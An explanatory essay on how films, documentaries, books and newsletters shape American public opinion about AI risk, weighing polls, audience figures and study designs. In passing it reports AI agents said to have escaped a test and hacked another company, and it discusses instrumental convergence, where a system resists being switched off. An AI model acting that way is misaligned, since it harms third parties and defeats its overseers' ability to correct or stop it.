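# How Non-Expert Media Shapes Public Understanding of AI Risk, and What Evidence It Rests On

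## What non-expert media on AI risk is and whom it reaches

AI risk means the possible harms of artificial intelligence. Some have already happened, such as discrimination by hiring software, fraud with cloned voices, and the suicide of a teenager after a prolonged relationship with a chatbot. Others are forecasts, such as people using a future system to make a weapon, or a system pursuing aims its makers never intended and resisting their attempts to correct it. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. This definition includes a world in which everyone survives but people can no longer overrule AI systems.

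Most people learn about AI risk from films, documentaries, popular books, newsletters, videos and the news rather than from research papers. Non-expert media means works for a general audience whose claims no specialist reviewer had to approve before release, whoever made them. Films and blog posts, even a Nobel laureate's, don't have to pass peer review, in which other specialists can demand changes to a scientific paper or reject it. The label describes how a work was produced, so a work of non-expert media can still be entirely accurate. Ordinary news reporting also fits the definition, and it is the main rival explanation whenever someone credits a film or a book with changing public opinion.

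### Who makes these works

Some people who make media about AI have no training in the subject, such as a screenwriter who invents a murderous computer or a TikTok user who recommends a chatbot as a therapist. Non-experts can leave out the dangers of AI as well as exaggerate them. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 English-language items about the use of large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in health. The items dated from December 2022 to December 2024 and came from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Their tone was generally positive and became more so over time. Items on TikTok and Reddit, where lay users write most of the material, were less likely than those from professional outlets to mention risks at all. The study covered only health and did not measure what audiences came to believe.

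Specialists also publish unreviewed work for the public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a blog post in favour of slowing the development of new models. *AI 2027*, an online scenario by a small group of forecasters, is a longer example. These authors know the field well, but nobody could make them remove a weak claim, and Amodei's company sells the technology he was writing about.

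In most documentaries, specialists speak but the filmmakers decide what the audience hears. *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which Channel 4 in Britain scheduled for 12 November 2026, centres on Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies present-day AI. Its director, Nick Holt, describes making it in *BTS* (Creamer, 2026), a feature in the trade magazine Televisual. His team had no scientific background and came to the subject as "complete outsiders". They decided early on to leave out anything technical and look for a human story. They used insect imagery (Hinton's father studied metamorphosis), archive footage of people in a television studio laughing at Hinton in the late 1980s, and chapters on the ambitions of men such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

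This shapes what a viewer takes away, which is partly the story of a mocked scientist who turned out to be right, but it doesn't make anything Hinton says on camera false. Reviewing the film for TheWrap, Weitzman (2026) thought its scariest takeaway might be the people who made AI, more than the AI itself. That conclusion is about character, and it comes as much from the editing as from anyone's expertise.

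Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely cited newsletter on AI, made a similar observation about *The AI Doc*, a 2026 American documentary in which the director Daniel Roher interviews researchers, critics and company heads. He wrote in his *Movie Review* that many of its editing choices "clearly come from an outsider without technical knowledge", and that he would have put less emphasis on weapons and physical destruction. He still admired the film and thought these choices helped show that it was sincere. Checking the transcript of a film like this line by line would show whether the speakers know their subject, but anyone judging it also has to ask whether the selection of material is fair to them.

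### Who counts as an expert

People disagree about who the specialists in AI risk are, because skill in building AI is different from having studied its dangers. An engine designer usually knows less than a road-safety researcher about why people crash. Hinton can explain how a neural network learns as well as anyone, but whether such networks will one day escape human control also depends on how they behave in untested situations, what rival companies do under pressure, and whether governments act in time. He has no special training in most of these subjects.

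Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also appears in *The AI Doc*, has the opposite profile. He has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, but he holds no university degree and has never built a leading AI system. His critics can call him unqualified on the technology, and his admirers can reply that most of the people building AI started thinking about its dangers late. Some people have both kinds of experience, such as Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But even he has no record of successful forecasts of this kind, because the event has never happened. Self-selection is also a problem, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, while people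 who think it is safe are more likely to build it.

Professionals disagree among themselves as well. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analyzed the interviews alongside millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found three ongoing disputes: whether AI comes about through top-down design or through abilities that emerge as computing power grows, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed development up or slow it down. Engineering knowledge cannot settle the third, because it depends on which risks a person thinks are worth taking. The 57 interviews are too few to estimate what share of the profession holds each view, but a producer looking for "an AI expert" can evidently find a qualified person on either side of each dispute.

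Having worked in the technology industry seems to make little difference to worry about human extinction. The polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The question did not name AI. Among all respondents, 41% were concerned, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry.

### How large the audiences are

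Fiction films have the largest audiences that outsiders can count. *Mercy*, a thriller in which a detective has to prove his innocence to an AI judge, led the American box office with $10.8 million in the weekend ending 25 January 2026. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), whose villain is an AI program that seizes control of nuclear arsenals, belongs to a far bigger franchise. Ticket sales measure how many people paid to see these films, but not whether viewers took the stories as information.

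Documentaries draw far smaller crowds in cinemas. *The AI Doc* took $646,020 in its opening weekend, about a seventeenth of what *Mercy* took in its weekend at number one. The Numbers (2026), a box-office tracking site with no stake in the film, lists a US total of $1,271,825 from 786 theatres over two weeks on its page *The AI Doc*. If tickets cost between $10 and $15, that total means roughly 85,000 to 127,000 admissions, or at most about one American adult in two thousand. The average theatre would have sold about 55 to 82 tickets over the whole opening weekend.

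When *The AI Doc* reached Netflix and other streaming services in September 2026, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. The Center campaigns on the social effects of technology, three of its co-founders appear in the film, and the announcement urges readers to share the film with five people. The figure is roughly the number of people with access to the services, not the number who watched the film. Other documentaries have had less exposure. *Ghost in the Machine*, which traces the influence of eugenics on the founders of Silicon Valley, premiered at the Sundance festival one day before *The AI Doc* but had no comparable run in commercial cinemas.

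The readership of books is harder to measure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. So did *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI and the people its growth has harmed. Newspapers compile such lists independently of publishers, but they print ranks, which can't be converted into numbers of readers. Claims about "copies in print" come from publishers, and many people never finish the books they buy.

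Essays and newsletters are mostly self-published, with no independent editor or publisher who could refuse them. The writer and the hosting platform know how many subscribers there are, but outsiders normally see only the public reactions and whatever figures the writer and platform choose to display. The Center's announcement about the hundreds of millions had 42 likes within days of being posted. Likes are a poor guide to readership, but they at least come from people other than the writer.

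YouTube displays a view count beside each video, including explainers by Robert Miles, whose channel covers AI safety research, and filmed episodes of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which consists of long interviews with AI researchers and executives. This count is more trustworthy than a creator's own estimate because it comes from the platform. But it measures plays, so it can count the same person several times and may include people who left after a minute. Podcast download counts usually become public only when the host or a sponsor announces them, and a phone can download an episode that its owner never plays.

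### How worried the public is

American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in September 2026. A researcher had just publicly quit Anthropic over fear of extinction, and OpenAI had disclosed that summer that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked into another company. The poll results make dramatic headlines, but they depend a good deal on how the questions were worded.

The highest figure, 73%, comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Because the question was about concern over a possibility, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be among the 73%.

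A poll of 2,064 adults, conducted by the research firm Public First for Politico from 13 to 15 September, came closer to asking how likely people think extinction is. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only the 17% clearly said extinction was likely, and it is unclear what probability respondents meant by "moderate". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which seems to concern the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". If it is the same poll, only about a quarter chose that answer, and the rest of the two-thirds saw a greater risk.

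People worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. This ordering needs explaining if the public simply got its fears from decades of killer-robot films.

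The best series for the trend over time is in McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, from the Pew Research Center. Pew has asked the same question since 2021, most recently of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the percentage of respondents who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
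|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, was spreading. *AI 2027*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and *The AI Doc* all appeared in 2025 or 2026, so they cannot have caused it, and the national average has barely moved since they came out. Within that average, however, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64 between 2024 and 2026. Young people may have become more concerned because they watch more videos about AI, but worry about jobs could also explain the rise. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from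 61% to 73% in the same two years, and the Pew question does not separate fear for one's career from fear for humanity.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares its latest polling with results from 2023. The share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The Public First poll also found more concern on the left, with 72% of respondents on the left and 61% on the right seeing at least a moderate risk, according to The Blaze. The rise among liberals alone is hard to explain if the main cause was films that both groups watched.

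People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that YouGov (2026) ran from 31 March to 2 April, 46% expected AI to affect society negatively and 31% positively, while 28% expected it to affect their own lives negatively and 31% positively. One possible reason is that people judge their own lives from experience and society from what they read and watch. If so, media would matter most for beliefs about AI's effect on society, but YouGov did not test this explanation.

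The September polling only partly shows where people hear about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. That figure covers a single story, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Still, it is a far larger share of the public than any cinema documentary reaches, and the other pollsters were conducting their surveys in the same weeks.

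### What each kind of study can show

Polls record what people believe. Researchers mostly use one of three study designs to find out whether a film or book influenced those beliefs.

In a correlational survey, researchers ask people about several things at once, such as what they watch and how worried they are, and look for answers that go together. Clearer Thinking, an organization that runs psychology studies, used one to study who worries about AI. Its statistical model explained 8% of the variance in people's concern (R² = 0.08). The model's typical error was only about 4% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone, so the characteristics in the model hardly help to predict how worried a given person is. Even a stronger correlation would not show what causes what. If viewers of AI documentaries worry more than other people, the documentaries may have worried them,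 worried people may seek out documentaries, or an interest in the news may lead to both.

A pre-post study asks the same people the same questions before and after they see something. This shows that the exposure came before any change in their answers, but often there is no comparison group. If a researcher surveyed a book club, handed out a book about extinction and surveyed the club again a month later, any change in its answers would include the effects of both the book and that month's news. A shorter gap reduces this problem but not the demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and their answers shift toward it.

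In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to watch the film or to join a comparison group that watches something else or nothing. Age, politics and existing worry are then about equal in the two groups, apart from luck, and news reaches both alike. Subtracting the comparison group's average answer from the viewers' average estimates the film's effect. Of the three designs, only this one supports a causal claim without much further argument. Participants may still guess the purpose, though, and in many experiments they watch only a short clip and answer questions minutes later. The researcher also picks the audience, whereas in ordinary life people choose what to watch and may already agree with it.

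An experiment also measures the effect per viewer, which has to be multiplied by the number of viewers to estimate the effect on the public. The highest estimate of American cinema admissions for *The AI Doc* is 127,000. If every one of those people went in unconcerned and came out alarmed, the national share of worried adults would rise by about a twentieth of a percentage point. The CBS News survey had a margin of error of 2.5 points, so no ordinary poll could have detected the change. Streaming, clips and press coverage may have brought the film to many more people than cinemas did, but ticket sales don't measure that wider reach.

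## Three views of what popular media does to public understanding

Many critics think popular media misleads people about AI. Others think it informs them about a danger that governments and companies are addressing too slowly. A few researchers suspect that audiences are hard to persuade either way and judge AI for their own reasons. People who fear extinction from AI and people who think that fear is a fantasy sometimes agree about the media's effect. Someone can also consistently hold one view about fiction and another about documentaries.

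### Popular media misleads

Ed Finn, the founding director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, argued in the *New York Times* piece "Don't Be Scared of Killer Robots" that killer-robot stories are "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because fiction affects what people decide to do, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers. He is concerned about lost attention as much as false belief. He said in ASU News' *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch* (2018) that people who are always looking over their shoulders for killer robots are not looking ahead to the outcomes they might want.

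Suppose a city council is deciding whether to buy software that ranks applicants for public housing. Councillors who picture a machine in revolt will ask whether staff can switch it off. They may forget to ask which past decisions the software learned from or how a rejected family can appeal, though those questions are far more likely to matter. The description of New America's conference *What Sci-Fi Futures Can (and Can't) Teach Us About AI Policy*, which Finn helped to lead, similarly contrasts real problems such as data-based discrimination and privacy invasion with far-fetched ones such as "Terminator" uprisings.

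Finn's project set out to catalogue the AI in existing books, films and games and to publish new stories that would be more useful to people who design and regulate AI. Both his complaint and this remedy assume that fiction powerfully influences how people think about technology. Finn asserts that influence in the announcement but does not measure it. If he is wrong, the harm from killer-robot films and the benefit of his new stories would both be small.

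Campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously have their own complaint about these films. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that when the institute first raised the dangers of AI, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The image suggests a machine that hates people, but she says actual AI systems have no malevolence. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about the same image in a 2018 interview. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of gun-carrying robots and a time traveller conclude that the idea is ridiculous.

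Finn thinks films about killer robots make people fear the wrong thing, while Piper thinks the same films make people laugh at something they should fear. Both could be right about different viewers. But the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned about human survival have evidently not dismissed the idea, even after forty years of Terminator films. Piper can reply that more of them would be very concerned, or would want something done, if the subject sounded less like a film.

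The pseudonymous forum writer skluug, who shares the worry about AI risk, collected these complaints in 2022 but argued that the comparison with *The Terminator* is fair. Skynet, the computer in the films, attacks because it sees people as a threat, not out of hatred, and in the second film it fights back when its panicked operators try to shut it down. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In skluug's view, campaigners confuse their listeners when they deny the resemblance and then describe a machine that exterminates humanity. According to a reply in *Followup on Terminator*, the comparison may win over some of the public but still put off the engineers and policy staff whose help campaigners need most.

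### Why a story is not evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, made a more general argument that applies however well a film portrays its computer. Evidence about the future has to come from the world, but authors choose a story's events to make a good story. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because such a film would be no fun to watch. Yet that outcome may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win. Someone who learned about extinction from films would therefore expect a long fight and a fair chance of victory.

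Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the point in one line:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the danger is not real)

Studios would make films about murderous machines whether or not such machines were possible, because the films sell tickets. The chance of seeing such films is therefore about the same either way, so the ratio in the bracket is about 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of films about friendly robots.

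Yudkowsky argued that correcting for Hollywood's known habits would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. An analyst can assign probabilities to three outcomes, but a screenwriter has to pick one and fill in the details, and every detail makes the whole less likely. If a scenario has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

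He also thought that films damage the earliest stage of thinking, when people choose which possibilities to consider. He measured evidence in bits, each of which halves the possibilities still open. He called the future shown in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition", which makes it one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. If these are all equally likely at the start, 98 bits of evidence reduce them to four, and a few more bits nearly settle the matter. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to get a scenario onto the shortlist. People who open a conversation by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* have skipped that step and taken their shortlist from a film. Nobody then asks what other kinds of artificial mind are possible, or how much depends on how people build the first ones.

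Yudkowsky claimed that people treat the Terminator story as something that happened once, in a place a bit like Earth, and ask whether it will happen again. He did not claim that viewers believe what they see, and pointed out that nobody who had watched the films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. His argument is hard to test with an opinion poll, because a film could change which questions people ask about AI without changing how many say they are worried.

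Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, gives a sympathetic explanation for why people rely on fiction. New technology has never destroyed a civilization, so there are very few real cases for comparison, and experts turn to fiction just as the public does. But fictional cases aren't evidence, even when real ones are scarce.

Yudkowsky's argument also counts against some of the remedies. The Future of Life Institute has run a contest for imagined futures with friendly AI and helped sponsor another for television scripts. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, this town is no better evidence about the future than Skynet. Javorsky can answer that she isn't using stories to forecast. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," she told Scientific American, and a story can help people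 imagine a possibility even if it doesn't show how likely it is.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to documentaries and books that argue a case. A filmed laboratory test really happened, even if an editor chose to include it, and readers of an argument can look for the step they reject. Yudkowsky was therefore consistent when he later wrote a popular book about extinction and appeared in *The AI Doc*.

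### People who dismiss extinction make the same complaint

Opponents of heavy regulation blame fiction too. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argued that the constant gloom of films about AI and robots "conditions the ground for public policy debates" and draws attention away from more immediate issues. It warned that lawmakers could slow or stop useful technology to prevent an imaginary worst case.

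Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak run the AI Now Institute, which wants tighter control of AI companies. Yet in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, they also contrasted talk of extinction, which they said calls science-fiction films to mind, with harms that are already real. Their argument is a version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI already does. The two sources agree about how science fiction affects the debate but would support opposite laws.

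*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats extinction warnings as the latest in a series of popular catastrophes that never came, such as the population bomb and peak oil. A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to be less confident in the next one, but for extinction it is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so any list of past extinction warnings will consist entirely of failures, even if the danger each time was considerable.

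In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* extended the complaint from fiction to true stories. It accused the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Geoffrey Hinton of retelling laboratory tests to large audiences without the instructions researchers had given the AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the idea behind such stories is old and mistaken. A person sent to get coffee does not start to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them, and she sees no reason to assume an AI would. Her argument is about what intelligence requires, and people who accept instrumental convergence would reply that a person has many other goals and scruples that a machine may lack.

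The essay concluded that there is no reason to fear an AI that develops a will to live and destroys people to avoid being shut down. But Mitchell added that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role. The hack that OpenAI's agents carried out that summer fits her warning, because a break-in does damage whether or not the intruder wants anything. Readers who accept the essay's conclusion still need to worry about the damage AI systems can do.

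### Popular media informs people about a danger institutions neglect

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said when *The AI Doc* opened that he hoped it would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI", referring to Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change and a 2020 documentary about social media. In the Associated Press report that WTOP carried, he argued that humanity can avoid a bad future only if people first see clearly that they are heading for one. He thought that if 99% of people understood the basics, they would say, "That doesn't sound good," and he wanted the film to start a movement.

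On this account, institutions are slow to act because too few people are pressing them. The film makes the point with a joke that New York regulates making a sandwich more than anyone regulates AI. Ted Tremper, one of the filmmakers, said that it assumes no knowledge and that his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, understood it. A research paper could not reach a viewer like him. The film also helps Harris's case by including hopeful views alongside its warnings. More than 40 people speak in it, including the heads of the leading AI companies, and some of them predict medical breakthroughs and greater freedom.

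Harris's 99% is a guess, and it assumes that people who understand the same facts will reach the same conclusion. The professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed understood much more than the basics and still disagreed about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. So a viewer who leaves *The AI Doc* more hopeful has not necessarily misunderstood it.

Asteroids are a better precedent than climate change for popular media that helped. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, described how the news covered a comet striking Jupiter and how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew wide attention. He said this coincided with lasting support from both American parties for a program to track dangerous asteroids. Both films are fiction, which counts against the view that invented disasters only mislead. But Ord said only that the events coincided, and the comet was real evidence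 that such impacts happen. Tracking asteroids is also cheap and threatens nobody's business. Ord was not optimistic that other causes could repeat the success.

### How likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention

Harris assumes that AI is dangerous enough to justify warning everyone. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives even people who think disaster is unlikely a reason to listen. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2024) argues that a warning deserves attention at a lower probability when the possible loss is larger.

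A 1% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) of 10, while a 50% chance of losing 10 has an expected loss of 5. The unlikely danger is therefore twice as serious, even though it has a 99% chance of causing no loss. The two would be equal if its probability fell to 0.5%. If removing a danger entirely costs C and the possible loss is L, doing so is worthwhile when the probability is above C ÷ L. When C is 4, that threshold is 40% for a loss of 10 and 0.4% for a loss of 1,000.

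Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets, had argued for hours that the seals might fail in cold weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. A modest chance of an explosion was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day, so the engineers did not have to show that one was likely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

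Price admits that the comparison is loose. The Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and there was a body whose job was to hear them. AI had no such body when he wrote, so he concludes that anyone able to influence the public discussion is responsible for weighing the warnings. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called extinction narratives "fearmongering" and asked people to talk about present risks. He thinks *Nature* lacked the expertise to be so sure, and he sees no reason why people can't attend to both kinds of risk.

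This argument is about whether to consider a warning. It doesn't show that any particular film describes the danger correctly, and Price was writing about a scientific journal, not Hollywood films. A documentary might be right to warn people and still leave them with a poor idea of what could go wrong.

How low the bar should be also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Price borrows a comparison between hospitals and courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price is firm that AI should be treated like a possible heart attack. That seems right if the warning leads to research or safety tests. But if it leads to a ban on advanced AI, a false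 alarm might delay medical treatments for years, which is the kind of loss Technology Liberation Front warns about.

### Anyone can invent a huge loss

An obvious objection to Price is that a low bar rewards exaggeration. Suppose a stranger claims that a loss of one billion is coming, and you give him one chance in ten million of being right. The expected loss is 100, ten times that of the 1% danger above. If you trust him less, he can make up for it by claiming a larger loss. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a practical version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments have to set priorities, and don't spend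 much time worrying about extinction by alien invasion.

Price answers first that a sensible listener asks who is raising the alarm, and that many of those raising it here are leading scientists in the field. His second answer is that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the case for concern doesn't depend on multiplying a minute chance by an enormous loss. The first answer has some force, although other leading scientists reject the warnings. The second is weaker than it looks, because Price takes the probabilities from a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many readers already regard AI as a grave danger. If the estimates themselves are unreliable, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, their size can't show that the danger is more than a mugger's threat.

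But unreliable numbers don't favour either side. Englander, a reader who replied to the two computer scientists, noted that they had called restrictive policies likely to increase existential risk. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident of that claim either. Either side can also imagine losses to support its case, whether extinction by AI or a plague that only a more advanced AI would have stopped.

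Price's principle is most defensible if we separate the evidence needed to investigate a claim from the evidence needed to believe it. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of losing 1,000, suppose the only protection costs 50. It isn't worth buying, because the expected loss is only 10. Now suppose a study costing 1 would show for certain whether the danger is real. You would pay 1 for the study and, in the 1% of cases where it finds a danger, 50 for protection, which adds 0.5 on average. Your expected cost would fall from 10 to 1.5. Even a study that missed half of all real dangers would reduce it to 6.25. So it is reasonable to investigate a danger that you are 99% sure doesn't exist and would not yet pay to prevent.

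An investigation is worthwhile only if its result could change what people do, so whoever raises the alarm has to explain how the loss would come about and what finding would count against it. Most invented losses fail this test. Pascal's mugger, for example, offers nothing to investigate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind present-day AI, gave a Canadian parliamentary committee a better reason to look. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he admitted that researchers disagree and that nobody has a crystal ball, but said computer science arguments explain how each of the terrible scenarios could happen. He asked governments to invest so that "we see through this fog better".

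Beyond the decision to investigate, each decision needs its own probability threshold. In a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher argued that the probability of doom matters only in relation to a specific decision, so an analyst should begin by asking at what probability that decision would change. As a hypothetical example, a government might fund safety research at 0.1%, require outside testing at 1% and halt development only at some much higher figure. Two people can therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about what to do, because they set different thresholds.

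Price sometimes asks for more than investigation. He suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. We know the accident rate for aviation because there are millions of flights a year. No study could show that the risk from a new technology is below one in ten million, so by this standard no amount of investigation would allow anyone to set the concern aside.

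### Audiences judge AI for reasons of their own

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, answered Finn in an article for Good Authority about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots" to get the public's attention, and defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. Carpenter and Young point out that both sides assume the films and the phrase influence the public. Their survey experiment found no effect of either on Americans in general, except among the keenest science-fiction fans.

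When Carpenter and Young asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed the weapons, only a few mentioned science fiction. The rest gave philosophical, moral and tactical reasons. People can easily arrive at such reasons without seeing a film, for instance by asking who would stand trial if a machine killed the wrong family. Carpenter and Young concluded that legitimate fears about the weapons explain the opposition better than scaremongering does.

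This view is more respectful of the public than Finn's, and that has political consequences. A general can discount people's dislike of autonomous weapons if it comes from *The Terminator*, but he owes them an answer if they have thought about who should decide to kill.

Some of the polling fits this view. Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI turning on humanity by itself, as Skynet does in the Terminator films. Concern also rose most sharply while ChatGPT was spreading, when millions of people could try the technology for themselves.

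People are bad at identifying where their opinions came from, however. Someone who says that a machine should never decide who dies may have got the idea from a film they saw at twelve and have since forgotten. Experiments also have trouble detecting this influence. They compare people who receive one more reminder of killer robots with people who don't, but both groups grew up in a country full of films about them, and an effect that both groups share won't show up as a difference between them. Views about weapons also tell us little about views on extinction. Most people have some idea of what a weapon does and who might misuse it, but they have little besides what others tell them to go on when judging how a machine cleverer than any human would behave.

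### Where the views part

The most basic dispute is whether popular works change beliefs at all. Harris's film can't start a movement unless it does. Carpenter and Young would expect little change from fiction, but their argument applies less to a documentary that gives reasons. Yudkowsky could be right even if no beliefs changed, as long as people asked different questions after seeing a film. A fair test would therefore record what people ask and what they would do, as well as how worried they say they are.

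People also disagree about whether concern for one danger displaces concern for another. Finn, *Nature*'s editors and the AI Now Institute assume that it does, while Price thinks a sensible society can address both. Both could be right, because a society may be able to worry about extinction and discrimination together even if most people, or most legislatures, fail to. If audiences are as hard to move as Carpenter and Young suspect, popular media can't be displacing much concern.

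People also dispute how well anyone checks the claims, and the answer depends on the type of claim. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews mostly about science and technology. It found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible, agree on the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

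A fact-checker could confirm every statement both men make about the present without resolving their disagreement. Speakers also left about a third of their causal claims unspoken, against 9% of their factual ones, so a checker working only from the transcript will miss many of the most important steps. One podcast cannot represent all popular media, and a language model may infer a step in an argument that the speaker never intended, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Still, the finding should trouble both critics who assume that better fact-checking would settle the argument and filmmakers who offer accurate facts as proof that their conclusion is sound.

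The remaining question is who should judge. Price would listen to experts, but he is sceptical of those who dismiss the danger, because they need to be much surer than those who warn of it. Finn's project brought novelists and futurists together with specialists in technology and policy. Harris trusts the public to reach the right conclusion once it has the facts, while Carpenter and Young think the public already has good reasons of its own for its views on autonomous weapons.

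## Whether films and novels change what people believe about AI

Finn and his critics disagree about whether watching a film about AI changes what people believe. Researchers can test this, but they have done so less often than either side's confidence suggests, and the main experiments concern weapons, household robots and cruel governments rather than AI that exterminates humanity. The results are mixed. A film about a friendly robot gave students a much clearer idea of what such robots do but did not make them noticeably more eager to use one, while a short extract from *The Hunger Games* made people more willing to justify political violence.

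### How a story could change a belief

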